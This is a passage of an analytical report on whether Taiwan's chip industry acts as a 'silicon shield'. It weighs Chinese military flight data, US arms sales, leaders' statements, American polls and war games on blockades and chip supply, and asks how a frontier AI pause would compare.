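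Taiwan's fabs, meanwhile, have moved further ahead. TSMC began large-scale production of 2-nanometre chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 these chips brought in 8 per cent of its wafer revenue, and 3-nanometre chips another 33 per cent. About two-fifths of its wafer revenue therefore comes from chips it does not yet make outside Taiwan.

The gap will narrow in the third quarter of 2027, when a second Arizona fab is due to start making 3-nanometre chips. A Japanese one should follow in 2028. But according to 张's translation of TSMC's October earnings call, the company plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. Two of the 13 are new 3-nanometre fabs in Tainan. TSMC is considering Texas for a further expansion, though it expects foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two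 percentage points this year and by three or four in the next few years.

American dependence on Taiwan has fallen little, if at all, since 2020, and has probably risen, because demand for AI chips grew much faster than production in Arizona. So far, the Arizona plants provide evidence only of how governments react when they expect dependence to fall later.

### Chinese military pressure by year

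Taiwan's defence ministry publishes daily counts of Chinese military aircraft near the island. The longest series covers flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, an area beyond its airspace where it asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves.

| Year | Flights into the zone | Large exercises around Taiwan | Changes in chip policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 380 | None | Huawei cut off; Arizona fab announced |
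| 2021 | About 960 | None | None of comparable size |
| 2022 | About 1,700 | August | CHIPS Act; October export controls |
| 2023 | About 1,700 | April | Controls tightened |
| 2024 | About 3,100 | May, October | Arizona starts production |
| 2025 | About 3,800 | April, December | $165bn plan; Trump agrees to H200 sales |
| 2026, to November | About 1,800 | None in the first half | H200 licences; trade deal |

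The figure for 2026 is an estimate. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) gives monthly totals that add up to 2,558 flights near Taiwan from January to November, including those that stayed outside the zone. Counted the same way, 2025 had more than 5,400 flights. The estimate assumes that 69 per cent of the 2026 flights entered the zone, the share that did so in October and November.

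The broad trend in the table supports the silicon shield much better than the timing within those years does. Flights increased while Washington was cutting China off and fell by about half in the year it relented. But they did not increase in 2023, the first full year of the national controls, and they nearly doubled in 2024, when Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist, became Taiwan's president. In 2026, flights averaged about 224 a month in the first half of the year, when almost no H200s had arrived in China, and slightly more, 243 a month, from July to November, when some were arriving.

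China's large military exercises around Taiwan have followed political events. China held the August 2022 exercise after Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, and the April 2023 exercise after President Tsai met Pelosi's successor as House Speaker in California. The two in 2024 came after President Lai's inauguration and his National Day speech. The December 2025 exercise began less than two weeks after the United States announced an $11 billion arms sale. China did not hold a large exercise in the weeks after it lost access to Nvidia's best chips in October 2022.

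Analysts have offered several reasons unrelated to chips for the lull in 2026. *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (Zhang, 2026) cites better relations between Beijing and Washington, American arms sales policy and unofficial contacts between Beijing and Taipei. Xi's purge of senior generals may also have disrupted the air force's plans.

The lull in flights may also partly reflect a change of method. Zhang reports that China increased its coastguard patrols as it reduced its flights. Connell counts 72 coastguard incursions from January to November 2026, including patrols in Taiwan's exclusive economic zone east of the island. In November China's navy kept an average of nearly eight ships a day around Taiwan, the most in any month of the year. Coastguard patrols give China practice for a quarantine, so anyone counting only aircraft could conclude that Taiwan is safer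 just as the risk of a quarantine is growing.

Beijing also adjusts its flights to the political calendar. Connell found that they averaged only four a day in the week of November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and that there were none on the day of Taiwan's local elections. Flight counts are probably better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of how close it is to attacking. China did not attack Taiwan in any of these years, so there is no failure of deterrence to explain.

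### Arms sales and the count of 41

American arms sales are a more direct measure of support for Taiwan. The US government must notify Congress of large sales before they go ahead. Domino Theory reported in 2024 that there had been at least 41 notifications of sales to Taiwan since TSMC and Washington began talking about an Arizona fab in 2017, compared with 27 in the previous decade. It cited these numbers as evidence that "chip diplomacy" had won Taiwan more foreign help.

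The raw comparison understates the change because the later period lasted only about seven and a half years. The rate roughly doubled, from 2.7 notifications a year to about 5.5. But the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* reports that the United States largely held up arms sales in 2007–2008 and again in 2011–2015, often because it wanted Beijing's cooperation on other matters. Those freezes took up roughly half of the earlier decade. Spread over the remaining five years, that decade's 27 notifications come to 5.4 a year, almost the same rate as after 2017.

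That adjustment overcorrects slightly, since officials tend to approve a backlog of sales when a freeze ends. It still suggests that most of the difference comes from Washington no longer suspending sales, and Washington may have done so for reasons unrelated to TSMC. Trump took office in 2017 and was initially much less worried about offending Beijing than Barack Obama had been. China's forces were also growing, which gave Taiwan more reason to buy weapons.

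The value of the sales changed less than their number:

| | 2007–2016 | 2017 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 27 | 41 |
| Notifications per year | 2.7 | About 5.5 |
| Approximate value | $24bn | $24bn |
| Value per year | $2.4bn | $3.2bn |

Inflation accounts for a good part of the remaining increase. The timing of the sales also counts against the argument that TSMC's American factories lead to more arms sales to Taiwan. Trump's first administration approved about $18 billion in sales, roughly two-thirds of it before TSMC announced the Arizona fab in May 2020. The Biden administration approved only about $8 billion in four years, even though Congress passed the CHIPS Act and TSMC built the fab in those years.

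Events since the count fit it even less well. Trump approved $11 billion in arms for Taiwan in December 2025, during the final stage of the trade talks. In January 2026, the month of the trade deal, Congress informally cleared the $14 billion package that Trump later called a negotiating chip, but the White House never sent the formal notification. The administration says it needs the munitions for the war with Iran, but the German Marshall Fund notes that many observers think Trump is accommodating Xi.

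By the end of November 2026, the administration had still not notified Congress of the US$14 billion arms package for Taiwan. The Republican congressman Michael McCaul had said in August that it would go to Congress soon, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). In September, Taiwan's defence minister insisted that American arms sales had not changed, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). Taiwan had promised more investment in American factories than ever before, so the delay suggests that such investment does not reliably secure arms sales.

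American promises to defend Taiwan have not moved in step with the new factories either. Biden said four times between August 2021 and September 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, before the Arizona factories had made any chips. Trump will not say whether it would. In May he said, "I'm not looking to have somebody go independent," which was closer to Beijing's preferred wording than the usual American position of not supporting independence. At their September summit Xi urged him to oppose independence outright, but Trump did not. According to Connell, no American or allied warship sailed through the Taiwan Strait in November.

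### Whether foreign plants weaken the shield

Under the basic silicon shield argument, Americans who can buy the same chips from Arizona have less reason to fight for Taiwan. ISDP argues that American pressure on TSMC and China's own production are together eroding the shield, and that Taiwan should make up for it with stronger defences, such as mines and small submarines.

Others think the plants tie the United States more closely to Taiwan. Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos argues in Ketagalan Media that with fabs abroad, more investors, workers and politicians would suffer from a war in the strait. He thinks Taiwan's leverage comes from its engineers and its lead in new processes, and will last as long as Arizona makes older chips. The Stimson Center is similarly hopeful, although it says many Taiwanese have lost trust in Washington because of its forceful methods.

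This second argument works only while the foreign plants still need Taiwan. An Arizona fab that depended on Taiwanese engineers and packaging would lose much of its value in a war, but one that could run by itself would become more valuable, because it would be one of the few places still making advanced chips. Investment in Arizona gives Americans a reason to protect the plants there, but not necessarily to protect Taiwan.

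The argument that foreign plants weaken the shield is also incomplete, because dependence could make a president hesitate to defend Taiwan as easily as it could be a reason to fight. A country that gets nearly all its accelerators from Taiwan would lose that supply as soon as a war began, even if it went on to win. Lutnick made a similar point in defending his 50-50 proposal, arguing that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan if the chips it needed to do so were stuck on the island. With enough production at home, Washington could fight a war it would otherwise try to avoid.

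The disagreement is partly about timing. Herrera Ramos expects the shield to hold for the rest of this decade but accepts that it could weaken later if Washington keeps pushing and the technology gap closes. ISDP acknowledges that TSMC keeps its most advanced production in Taiwan. The Arizona plants have made too few chips to settle the disagreement, and the evidence up to 2026 is about equally compatible with the plants helping Taiwan, harming it or making no difference.

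### What else changed at the same time

China's military growth is the largest complication. Its official defence budget rose from about 1.27 trillion yuan in 2020 to 1.78 trillion in 2025, and its air force and navy acquired many new aircraft and ships. A larger force will usually train more, regardless of its government's views on chips. It also makes an invasion look more feasible, which gives American officials more reason to arm Taiwan and to want a second source of chips.

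Changes of government matter nearly as much. The United States had three changes of administration between 2017 and 2025, and American policy on arms sales, tariffs and promises to defend Taiwan changed with them. Lai succeeded Tsai as Taiwan's president in 2024. A seven-year record is too short to reliably separate the effect of a new president from the effect of a chip policy that president introduced.

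Chinese pressure may be a cause of lower dependence as well as a result of it, because fear of a Chinese attack is one of the main reasons for building fabs in Arizona. Biden signed the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022, while Chinese forces were still exercising around Taiwan. Congress had spent more than a year on the bill, so the exercises did not cause it, but someone looking only at annual figures could easily conclude that the law had provoked Beijing.

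Given these problems, a moderate effect in either direction is still possible, but a very strong one is harder to believe. China lost legal access to the best AI accelerators for more than three years without attacking Taiwan, and American arms sales rose and fell with little relation to TSMC's investments.

### How a pause would differ

Export controls cut off one group of TSMC's customers but left the rest free to buy more, so losing Huawei barely affected the company's revenue. If a frontier AI pause capped accelerators worldwide, no other customers would be able to take over the lost orders, and Taiwan could lose much more income than it did in 2020.

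A pause differs even more from the Arizona policy. New fabs in Arizona give American buyers another source of chips, but a pause would leave production where it is. A company that wanted a 3-nanometre phone processor would still have to get it from Taiwan. A pause could even slow the development of alternatives. Shortages at TSMC are one of the main reasons its customers try Samsung or Intel, and those shortages would ease if AI companies stopped ordering. TSMC would also have a commercial reason to cut its overseas plans first, because it earns less abroad. American tariffs discourage such cuts in the United States, since Taiwanese companies can avoid some tariffs only by investing there.

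The closest precedent for a worldwide fall in demand is the chip slump that began in late 2022. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9 per cent in dollar terms in 2023, and no factory moved because of it. Chinese flights into Taiwan's air defence zone stayed at about 1,700 that year, and Washington kept approving arms sales. But the slump was small, and most people expected demand to recover within about a year. A pause might cut orders by far more, and governments might expect it to last.

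## What Chinese and American leaders and the American public say about chips

Flights and arms sales show what governments did, but to learn why, researchers have to rely largely on what leaders and voters say. That evidence is hard to use, because people can easily say things they don't mean and politicians choose arguments to suit their audience.

### China's official reasons for unification

China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 lists three situations in which the government would use force: Taiwan secedes, something happens that would lead to secession, or peaceful unification becomes impossible. All three concern the island's political status. Xi Jinping also talks about Taiwan in terms of its political status. In his speech to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, nine days after Washington announced its export controls, he said that unification "must be realised" and linked it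 to the "rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation. In a different part of the speech, he promised to win the battle for key technologies.

Chinese planners treat the lack of advanced chips as an industrial problem. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts great weight on making advanced chips and AI at home, according to War on the Rocks. The party leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies in its proposals for the plan, published in October 2025. It discussed Taiwan separately, in its usual language about peaceful relations and unification.

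Beijing's official silence about chips is weak evidence that they are irrelevant to its Taiwan policy, because Beijing would also have reason to stay silent if it wanted them. Its public case for unification rests on kinship and history, and openly claiming TSMC would make unification look like theft. Such a claim might also prompt engineers to leave and encourage the Dutch and American governments to prepare to disable TSMC's chipmaking machines. The age of Beijing's claim to Taiwan, which Sacks pointed to, is better evidence that chips have at most added to an older motive.

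### Chinese calls to take TSMC

The best-known call to seize TSMC came in June 2022 from Chen Wenling, chief economist of a state-backed think tank in Beijing. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, quotes her as saying that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC". Chen also complained that TSMC was moving production to the United States.

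McKinney cites Chen as evidence that influential people in China consider TSMC when weighing an invasion, but he leaves out her condition about sanctions. Chen was describing what China should do once the West had cut it off, not arguing that the fabs were worth a war in normal times. Copeland would also expect a dependent country to fight once it had been cut off. By Chen's reasoning, a pause that bound everyone would give China no new reason to attack, but a pause aimed at China might look like the start of those sanctions.

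McKinney's other example is Chen Feng, a popular columnist, who wrote in December 2022 that Taiwan's chip industry could be a "springboard" for China's economic transformation. But the column's title describes the dawn of peaceful unification as quietly rising. Someone who expects to get the industry peacefully has a reason to wait and keep it intact, so the column supports patience at least as much as invasion. McKinney accepts that his two examples do not settle the question. Neither writer makes policy, and China's censors letting both publish shows only that the idea is acceptable in public.

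Chinese officials mostly bring up TSMC to turn Taiwanese people against Washington. In December 2021, soon after McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded, the Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal. McKinney describes a long campaign afterwards in which Chinese-linked sources claimed that the United States planned to "blow up TSMC" and almost always left out that the proposal applied only to an invasion. By May 2023 Taiwan's defence minister was promising not to let the Americans blow up TSMC. The Taiwan Affairs Office has since accused Taiwan's ruling party of giving TSMC away and letting it become an American company.

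McKinney reads the campaign as a sign that Beijing expects to capture working factories. But the campaign would make just as much sense if Beijing didn't care about the factories and only wanted Taiwanese people to distrust the United States. The complaints about Arizona are a little more informative. If Chinese leaders thought that dependence on Taiwan's chips would bring the United States into a war, they should welcome new TSMC fabs elsewhere. Since they complain instead, either they don't believe this or they value the propaganda more than reducing that dependence.

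### How American officials talk about chips

American officials usually cite allies, commitments and geography as reasons to defend Taiwan. They usually bring up chips to argue for building factories in the United States.

President Biden's promises to defend Taiwan fit this pattern. In August 2021, he listed Taiwan with NATO, Japan and South Korea as places the United States had made commitments to. In Tokyo in May 2022, he said that taking Taiwan by force would "dislocate the entire region". At TSMC's building site in Arizona in December 2022, he talked about supply instead, saying that Apple had been buying all its advanced chips abroad and would now bring more of its supply chain home.

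His officials gave stronger warnings. In July 2022, while pressing Congress to fund new fabs, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called American dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips "untenable and unsafe". Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told senators in 2023 that a halt to TSMC's production could cost the world economy between $600 billion and more than $1 trillion a year for the first several years. Both described how large the loss would be, but neither promised that the United States would fight to prevent it.

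In a Bloomberg interview published in July 2024, Trump complained that Taiwan had taken America's chip business and said it should pay for its own defence. He also said in the interview, as McKinney records, that China would hesitate to bombard the island because "they don't want to lose all those chip plants", which he called the "apple of President Xi's eye". McKinney thinks this may be overstated but is not misguided. If Trump is right, though, the plants may affect how China attacks more than whether it does, because a blockade or quarantine would leave them standing.

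When Trump announced TSMC's larger American investment in March 2025, he said a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would be a "catastrophic event", but that the new factories would at least leave the United States with a big part of the industry. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 50-50 proposal later that year followed the same reasoning. In January 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the concentration of high-end chipmaking in Taiwan the biggest single threat to the world economy.

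In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, the Trump administration wrote that Taiwan gets attention "partly because of Taiwan's dominance of semiconductor production", but mostly because of its location between Northeast and Southeast Asia and on the way to the wider Pacific. The administration ranked chips second even though AI had made them more valuable than ever. The strategy is not a war plan, and its drafters may care more about geography than the president does, but this ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that chips are the main reason Washington would fight.

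After the May 2026 summit, Trump called a delayed arms package a negotiating chip, which suggests that he gives even less weight to any fixed interest in Taiwan. If he thought American industry could not survive without the island, talking this way would be a large risk, although he may have been bluffing.

Vivek Ramaswamy, a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, came closest to stating the protector version of the silicon shield as policy. In August 2023 he said that the United States should defend Taiwan until the US achieved "semiconductor independence", which he promised by 2028, and that the US commitment would change after that. Under a president who held this view, lower US dependence on Taiwan's chips would directly reduce Taiwan's protection. Other Republicans attacked him for it, and he lost the nomination.

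### Doubts about the shield and the replies to them

McCallion works for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. He argues that the chips fail as a deterrent whether or not economic loss can deter China. If it can, China will probably wait until it can make its own chips and then attack. If China is willing to accept the much greater losses of fighting the United States, losing the chips will not stop it.

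In the first half of this argument, McCallion concedes more than seems intended, because if China waits, it has been deterred for now. In the second half, McCallion overlooks that a government might accept either the risk of war with the United States or the loss of its chips, but not both. This is McKinney's point about costs "on the margin".

McCallion's case against fighting for chips is stronger. He cites a 2021 industry study that estimated that losing Taiwan's foundries for a year would cut electronics makers' revenue by $490 billion, about half a per cent of world output. Replacing the foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. By comparison, the research organisation RAND estimated in 2016 that a year of severe war would shrink the American economy by 5 to 10 per cent and China's by 25 to 35 per cent. Bloomberg's later estimates put a much higher value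 on the chips, but still show the United States losing about twice as much in a war as in a blockade. Fighting would also stop Taiwan's chip shipments.

Supporters of a firm commitment can reply that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so the cost of the war doesn't matter. McCallion answers that deterrence amounts to saying one would prefer war to a loss above a certain size, and Beijing may not believe that the United States would give up 5 or 10 per cent of its economy to avoid a smaller loss. He would probably be right if chips were the only American interest in Taiwan. But the United States also has interests there because of its alliances and Taiwan's location, so chips need only add to a case that those interests already support.

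He also worries that strengthening deterrence could provoke an attack, since Beijing might decide to act before its chances got worse. He would rather lower tensions and use the time to build fabs in the United States and allied countries. In a footnote he adds that Taiwan's faith in the shield has probably contributed to its low defence spending. If so, a pause that weakened this faith might push Taiwan to arm itself faster, which would partly make up for any protection it lost.

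The Council on Foreign Relations takes a position between McCallion's and the silicon shield argument. It accepts that the chip industry "acts as a brake" by making an attack more expensive, but expects China to attack regardless of the economic damage if Taiwan formally declared independence. David Sacks, the council's Taiwan specialist (not the investor of the same name who advised Trump on AI), had made a similar point about the fabs in his criticism of McKinney and Harris. The council's view seems the most reasonable reading of China's statements. Chips might then help deter an attack in a crisis where Beijing had a choice, but hardly matter if it believed it was losing Taiwan for good.

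Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the New York Times in 2023 that semiconductors would neither lead China to invade Taiwan nor stop it from invading. He thought the outcome depended on whether Washington and Beijing could maintain the status quo. Two years earlier he had been more hopeful, telling the American programme 60 Minutes that the world needed Taiwan's technology and so would not let a war happen. Liu had customers to reassure both times, and because foreign commentators kept talking about destroying TSMC, he also had good reason to play down its military importance.

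Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and his co-authors urged Taiwan and its friends in *The Boiling Moat* (2024) to fill the Taiwan Strait with anti-ship missiles, drones and mines. They think Xi is committed to taking the island and that only military force will stop him. Pottinger and McCallion disagree about almost everything the United States should do, but neither would expect a fall in chip sales to have much effect on Beijing's decisions.

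In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026), also of Defense Priorities, welcomes TSMC's investment in Arizona but warns that it may come to look like "a large bribe" to draw the United States into a war. He insists that protecting factories in Taiwan cannot justify fighting a nuclear power near its own coast. Goldstein assumes that American plants will strengthen the US tie to Taiwan, whereas ISDP, which wants a stronger Taiwan, fears they will weaken it. Voters' opinions offer some evidence on which of them is right.

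### Why polls on defending Taiwan disagree

Pollsters have found anywhere from a tenth to three-quarters of Americans willing to fight for Taiwan. The high figures come mainly from the Reagan Institute, part of Ronald Reagan's presidential foundation, which favours a strong military. In its *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), 70 per cent of 1,257 adults supported "military actions" to defend Taiwan from an invasion or blockade. Weeks later, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Grow More Supportive of Aiding Taiwan in a China Crisis* (2025) found much less support for sending troops.

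Polls in 2026 varied just as widely. Boyer's *Americans Dislike China, Waver on Whether To Help Taiwan* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll, taken as Trump returned from Beijing, in which fewer than 40 per cent supported using military force. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) followed in the days after November's midterm elections. According to Epoch Times Taiwan's *美民調：7成支持必要時動武保台* (2026), 70 per cent of respondents thought the United States should be willing to use force. A day later, Sing Tao Daily's *美國最新民調：僅一成民眾支持出兵防衛台灣* (2026) reported a think-tank poll in which about 11 per cent supported direct defence by American forces.

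| Poll | What respondents could support | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan Institute, June 2025 | "Military actions" against an invasion or blockade | 70% |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, summer 2025 | Using the navy to break a blockade | 47% |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, summer 2025 | Sending troops to Taiwan | 43% |
| Reagan Institute, November 2025 | Committing "US forces" | 60% |
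| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Using military force | Under 40% |
| Reagan Institute, November 2026 | Being willing to use force | 70% |
| Think-tank poll, December 2026 | Direct defence by American forces | About 11% |

Opinion cannot have swung this far in eighteen months, so most of the variation must come from the questions. "Military actions" could mean anything from escorting cargo ships to firing missiles from a submarine, while "sending troops to Taiwan" suggests soldiers dying in ground combat. Some pollsters also mention the danger. Kafura, Jin and colleagues write in *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait* that the Chicago Council's blockade question mentioned the risk of a direct conflict with China. The Taipei Times reported that 58 per cent of respondents in the council's 2024 survey opposed putting American forces in a position that could lead to war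 with China.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In the 11 per cent poll, most respondents preferred diplomatic, economic or military aid, so they were probably choosing between ways to help. Someone who would accept war as a last resort can still prefer sanctions. Many people also say they are unsure when given that option. Kafura and colleagues found that only 38 per cent of Americans favoured a standing commitment to defend Taiwan, but at least 40 per cent had no opinion.

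Earlier questions in a poll can also influence the answers. In June 2025 the Reagan Institute asked about defending Taiwan immediately after a series of questions about Chinese threats to the American homeland, including spying and the purchase of farmland near military bases. Those questions may have made respondents more willing to support using force.

In November 2024 the institute asked about "US ground troops" and found 48 per cent in favour. A year later it asked about "US forces" and found 60 per cent in favour. Most of this 12-point rise was probably a real change of opinion rather than an effect of the new wording. Support for five other ways of helping Taiwan, such as sanctions and a no-fly zone, rose by 6 to 15 points over the same year with no change in wording. The Chicago Council also found more support for troops and for breaking a blockade in 2025 than in 2024.

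The lower figures are probably closer to what a president would face, because anyone deciding whether to fight China would know the risks and the alternatives. But none of the figures is a forecast, because many voters have barely thought about Taiwan, and a president's decision to defend or abandon it would change some of their minds.

### How much chips matter to American voters

The Reagan Institute also tested arguments for defending Taiwan. In June 2025 each respondent heard three of six reasons and said whether each made them more likely to support committing American forces. Chips did best, by a single point:

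| Reason | More likely to support |
|---|---|
| Taiwan is one of the largest producers of semiconductors | 71% |
| Its defence is critical for allies such as Japan | 70% |
| Failure would show that the US does not stand up for its friends | 70% |
| Taiwan is a key strategic partner | 69% |
| Failure would show that the US is no longer the dominant power | 64% |
| Taiwan has a democratically elected government | 60% |

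These figures overstate the arguments' effect. Support for military action rose from 70 to 78 per cent after respondents heard their three reasons, so most of those who said that chips made them "more likely" to support it had evidently supported it already. The 8-point rise also reflects all three arguments together, and any one of them accounts for only a modest share. Taiwan News reported that support rose by 10 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats.

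People also mention chips much less when nobody prompts them. In November 2025, 77 per cent of respondents told the Reagan Institute that it was important for the American military to defend Taiwan. When the institute asked them why, without offering any answers, only 14 per cent of them (about 11 per cent of all respondents) gave an economic reason, a category that includes supply chains. More mentioned alliances (23 per cent) or democracy and sovereignty (16 per cent).

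Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao (2025), in *Chips and democracy*, measured the effect of chips more directly, with two survey experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different descriptions of a situation and compare how many in each group support a policy. These two tested whether Americans would be more willing to intervene for a country if it was a democracy, and whether they would be more willing if it made advanced chips. One took place during a severe chip shortage and the other after supply had stabilised.

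During the shortage, advanced chip production significantly raised support for intervention, but the effect diminished after supply recovered. Democracy had a more consistent effect across the two experiments. Lin and colleagues conclude that the silicon shield has some evidence behind it, but that chips alone may not reliably make the American public more willing to support intervention on a country's behalf.

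The contrast between the two experiments matters for a pause because dependence outlasted the shortage. Most advanced chips still came from Taiwan, and an attack would have been about as damaging as before, but people no longer had to wait months for a car or a games console. Voters seem to respond much more to shortages they can feel than to dependence that causes them no trouble, probably because a shortage makes the loss easy to imagine. If so, a pause that ended today's shortages at TSMC could reduce American support for Taiwan even if dependence stayed the same.

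That is some of the best evidence for the worry that a pause would endanger Taiwan, but anything else that changed between the two surveys could explain the difference, because Lin and colleagues could randomise the descriptions in each experiment but not the state of the chip market. The Chicago Council's figures appear to show the same pattern, with support for using troops at a record 52 per cent in 2021, during the shortage, according to the Taipei Times, and at 36 per cent in 2024. But the Reagan Institute's figure for ground troops rose from 40 to 48 per cent over the same three years.

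A Chinese attack would also create its own chip shortage. By the time a president had to decide whether to fight, phones and cars would be running short again, and support might return to the level Lin and colleagues found in their first experiment. Chinese planners could foresee this. A pause would weaken the effect only to the extent that voters cared about AI accelerators in particular, and they may not care much. The reason that did best in the Reagan Institute's survey did not mention AI. It described semiconductors as parts for "computers, cars, cellphones, and other devices," which Americans would still need during a pause.

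Lin and colleagues also found that Americans' support for defending a country rises when that country builds advanced chip plants in the United States. The basic silicon shield argument predicts the opposite. The researchers suggest that Americans also care about fairness and partnership, and feel they owe more to a country that invests in theirs. The finding supports Goldstein's prediction over ISDP's, at least for public opinion. Taiwan could therefore lose some goodwill during a pause if TSMC responded to falling orders by cancelling its Arizona plants.

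## War games, forecasts and studies of the AI race

No Chinese leader has yet had to choose between attacking Taiwan and keeping access to its chips, nor has an American president had to decide whether to fight for them, so researchers study these decisions using invented crises. In a war game, players act as governments or armed forces, the organisers work out the results of their decisions, and the players decide again.

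War games are good at exposing practical problems, such as how soon Taiwan would run out of natural gas. They can't show how likely a war is, because the organisers usually make war part of the scenario. They also can't show the effect of anything the organisers leave out or keep the same in every game, and organisers often do one or the other with chips.

### The CSIS invasion and blockade games

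The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran the best-known war games. For *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023, its researchers played out a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, and Taiwan kept its autonomy. But in those victories the defenders lost tens of thousands of military personnel, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy.

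Because every game began with China invading, the results are evidence about China's chance of success and its military costs, but not about whether fear of losing chips would have deterred Beijing.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), from a later CSIS project, describes 26 war games about a blockade of Taiwan set in 2028. Each game starts after China has declared a zone around Taiwan that ships may enter only with China's approval. In 21 of the games, the organisers fixed how far each side could escalate, from coastguard boarding parties to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland. Players then fought for up to 20 weeks of game time, while a model tracked how much cargo reached Taiwan and how much electricity the island could still produce.

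| What China does | Who resists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coastguard and militia board ships | Taiwan, in its own waters only | 13% of merchant ships get through |
| Coastguard and militia board ships | Taiwan's navy and air force | Taiwan destroys hundreds of Chinese vessels; life there is back to normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan, with American munitions | China destroys 40% of inbound ships |
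| All-out conventional war | Taiwan, the United States and Japan | 5% of merchant voyages end in loss; about 20,500 deaths on Taiwan's side and 13,500 on China's |

In the other five games, the players chose their own level of escalation. Most teams were reluctant to escalate but answered each perceived escalation with a small one of their own. Two of these games ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Cancian concludes that a blockade would be damaging and risky for Beijing.

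Chips appear mainly in a separate calculation of what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan. Natural gas would run out in about ten days. By the third week most manufacturing would have fallen by half, but chip production would continue, partly because chipmakers could get some of their materials by air. In the ninth week coal would run out, electricity would fall to 24 per cent of its normal level and the fabs would stop. With larger fuel stocks and rationing, Taiwan could still make half its usual number of chips in the twelfth week.

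The CSIS researchers did not model what the loss of those chips would do to other countries. In the 21 fixed games, the organisers also decided in advance whether the United States would fight, so these games give no evidence on whether dependence on chips would bring a protector into the war. Cancian recommends that Taiwan and the United States prepare for a blockade, partly so that other countries will not press Taiwan to submit in the hope of getting normal trade back quickly. The more those countries need Taiwan's chips, the more tempted they would be to apply that pressure.

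### Games in which chips were the problem

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a RAND exercise focused on chips. The players were American officials, congressional representatives and people from industries that use chips. In the opening scenario, China imposes a quarantine on Taiwan in 2025 that lets most goods through but blocks exports of advanced chips to the United States.

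The exercise then split into two versions. In one, Taiwan's leaders agree to unify peacefully and China takes over the fabs in working order. The government players wanted to respond at once, for example by restricting the flow of intellectual property to Taiwan. The industry players wanted to keep buying chips. They thought the US government, which might cut them off from their supplier, was a bigger threat to their business than China, at least in the short term.

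In the other version, Taiwan refuses to unify and tries to appease both sides by halting exports of advanced chips to everyone. China responds by cutting off most of the island's fuel, which shuts down all chip production. Industry and government now agreed that Washington would have to ration the remaining chips. Several players suggested stockpiling, but that would not work for advanced processors because each is designed for a particular product. New fabs would take two to five years, even on optimistic assumptions. The United States then had to choose between abandoning Taiwan and accepting what could be a years-long depression.

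Dependence on chips influenced the players in this exercise and pushed the industry side towards an accommodation with China. This supports the worry, from the debate over destroying the fabs, that a country which badly needs the chips may come to terms with whoever controls them. But the organisers had ruled out war, so nobody could choose to fight for the chips. Some players looked for military options anyway, even in the version where Taiwan had agreed to unify. The exercise also had no Chinese team, so it could not test whether Beijing would hold back for fear of losing its own supply.

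Martin and colleagues at RAND concluded that Taiwan's dominance of chipmaking makes it more vulnerable, and that spreading production elsewhere would make the United States and its allies more willing to support Taiwan. That is a reasonable inference from how trapped the players felt, but the researchers did not repeat the exercise with less dependence on Taiwanese chips to test whether the players would be more willing to act.

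A game run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, did include a Chinese team, along with American and Taiwanese teams. *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes the game, which 30 participants played online in April 2021. In the game, the crisis began in 2025, when corrupted code stopped production at three TSMC plants for two months. The teams had four turns, each representing a year, to gain an advantage without going to war.

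In a war game run by CNAS (2022), the American team wrongly assumed that Taiwan would go along with its plans. When it wanted to evacuate chip engineers to the United States, the Taiwanese team resisted for fear of a brain drain. Chips did change a team's choice in this case, because the Taiwanese players put keeping their industry at home ahead of pleasing their most important protector. However, CNAS ran the game only once, and it might have gone differently with other players.

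*Taiwanese Silicon Shield* (Harris, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Salve Regina University, came closest to a direct test of the silicon shield. Keenan Harris wrote new rules that added a chip supply chain to SIGNAL, a game that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two American national laboratories designed to study nuclear escalation. Most war games are one-off events, but thousands of people have played SIGNAL, so researchers can change one feature of it and compare the outcomes statistically.

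In Harris's preliminary analysis, concentrating chip production in one place significantly affected how players positioned their forces and whether they escalated to nuclear weapons. The shield delayed the failure of deterrence in the game but made failure more likely in later rounds. Harris suggests that dependence raises the stakes, so countries may feel they have to use force either to secure the chips (the protector's reason to fight) or to deny them to someone else (the attacker's motive).

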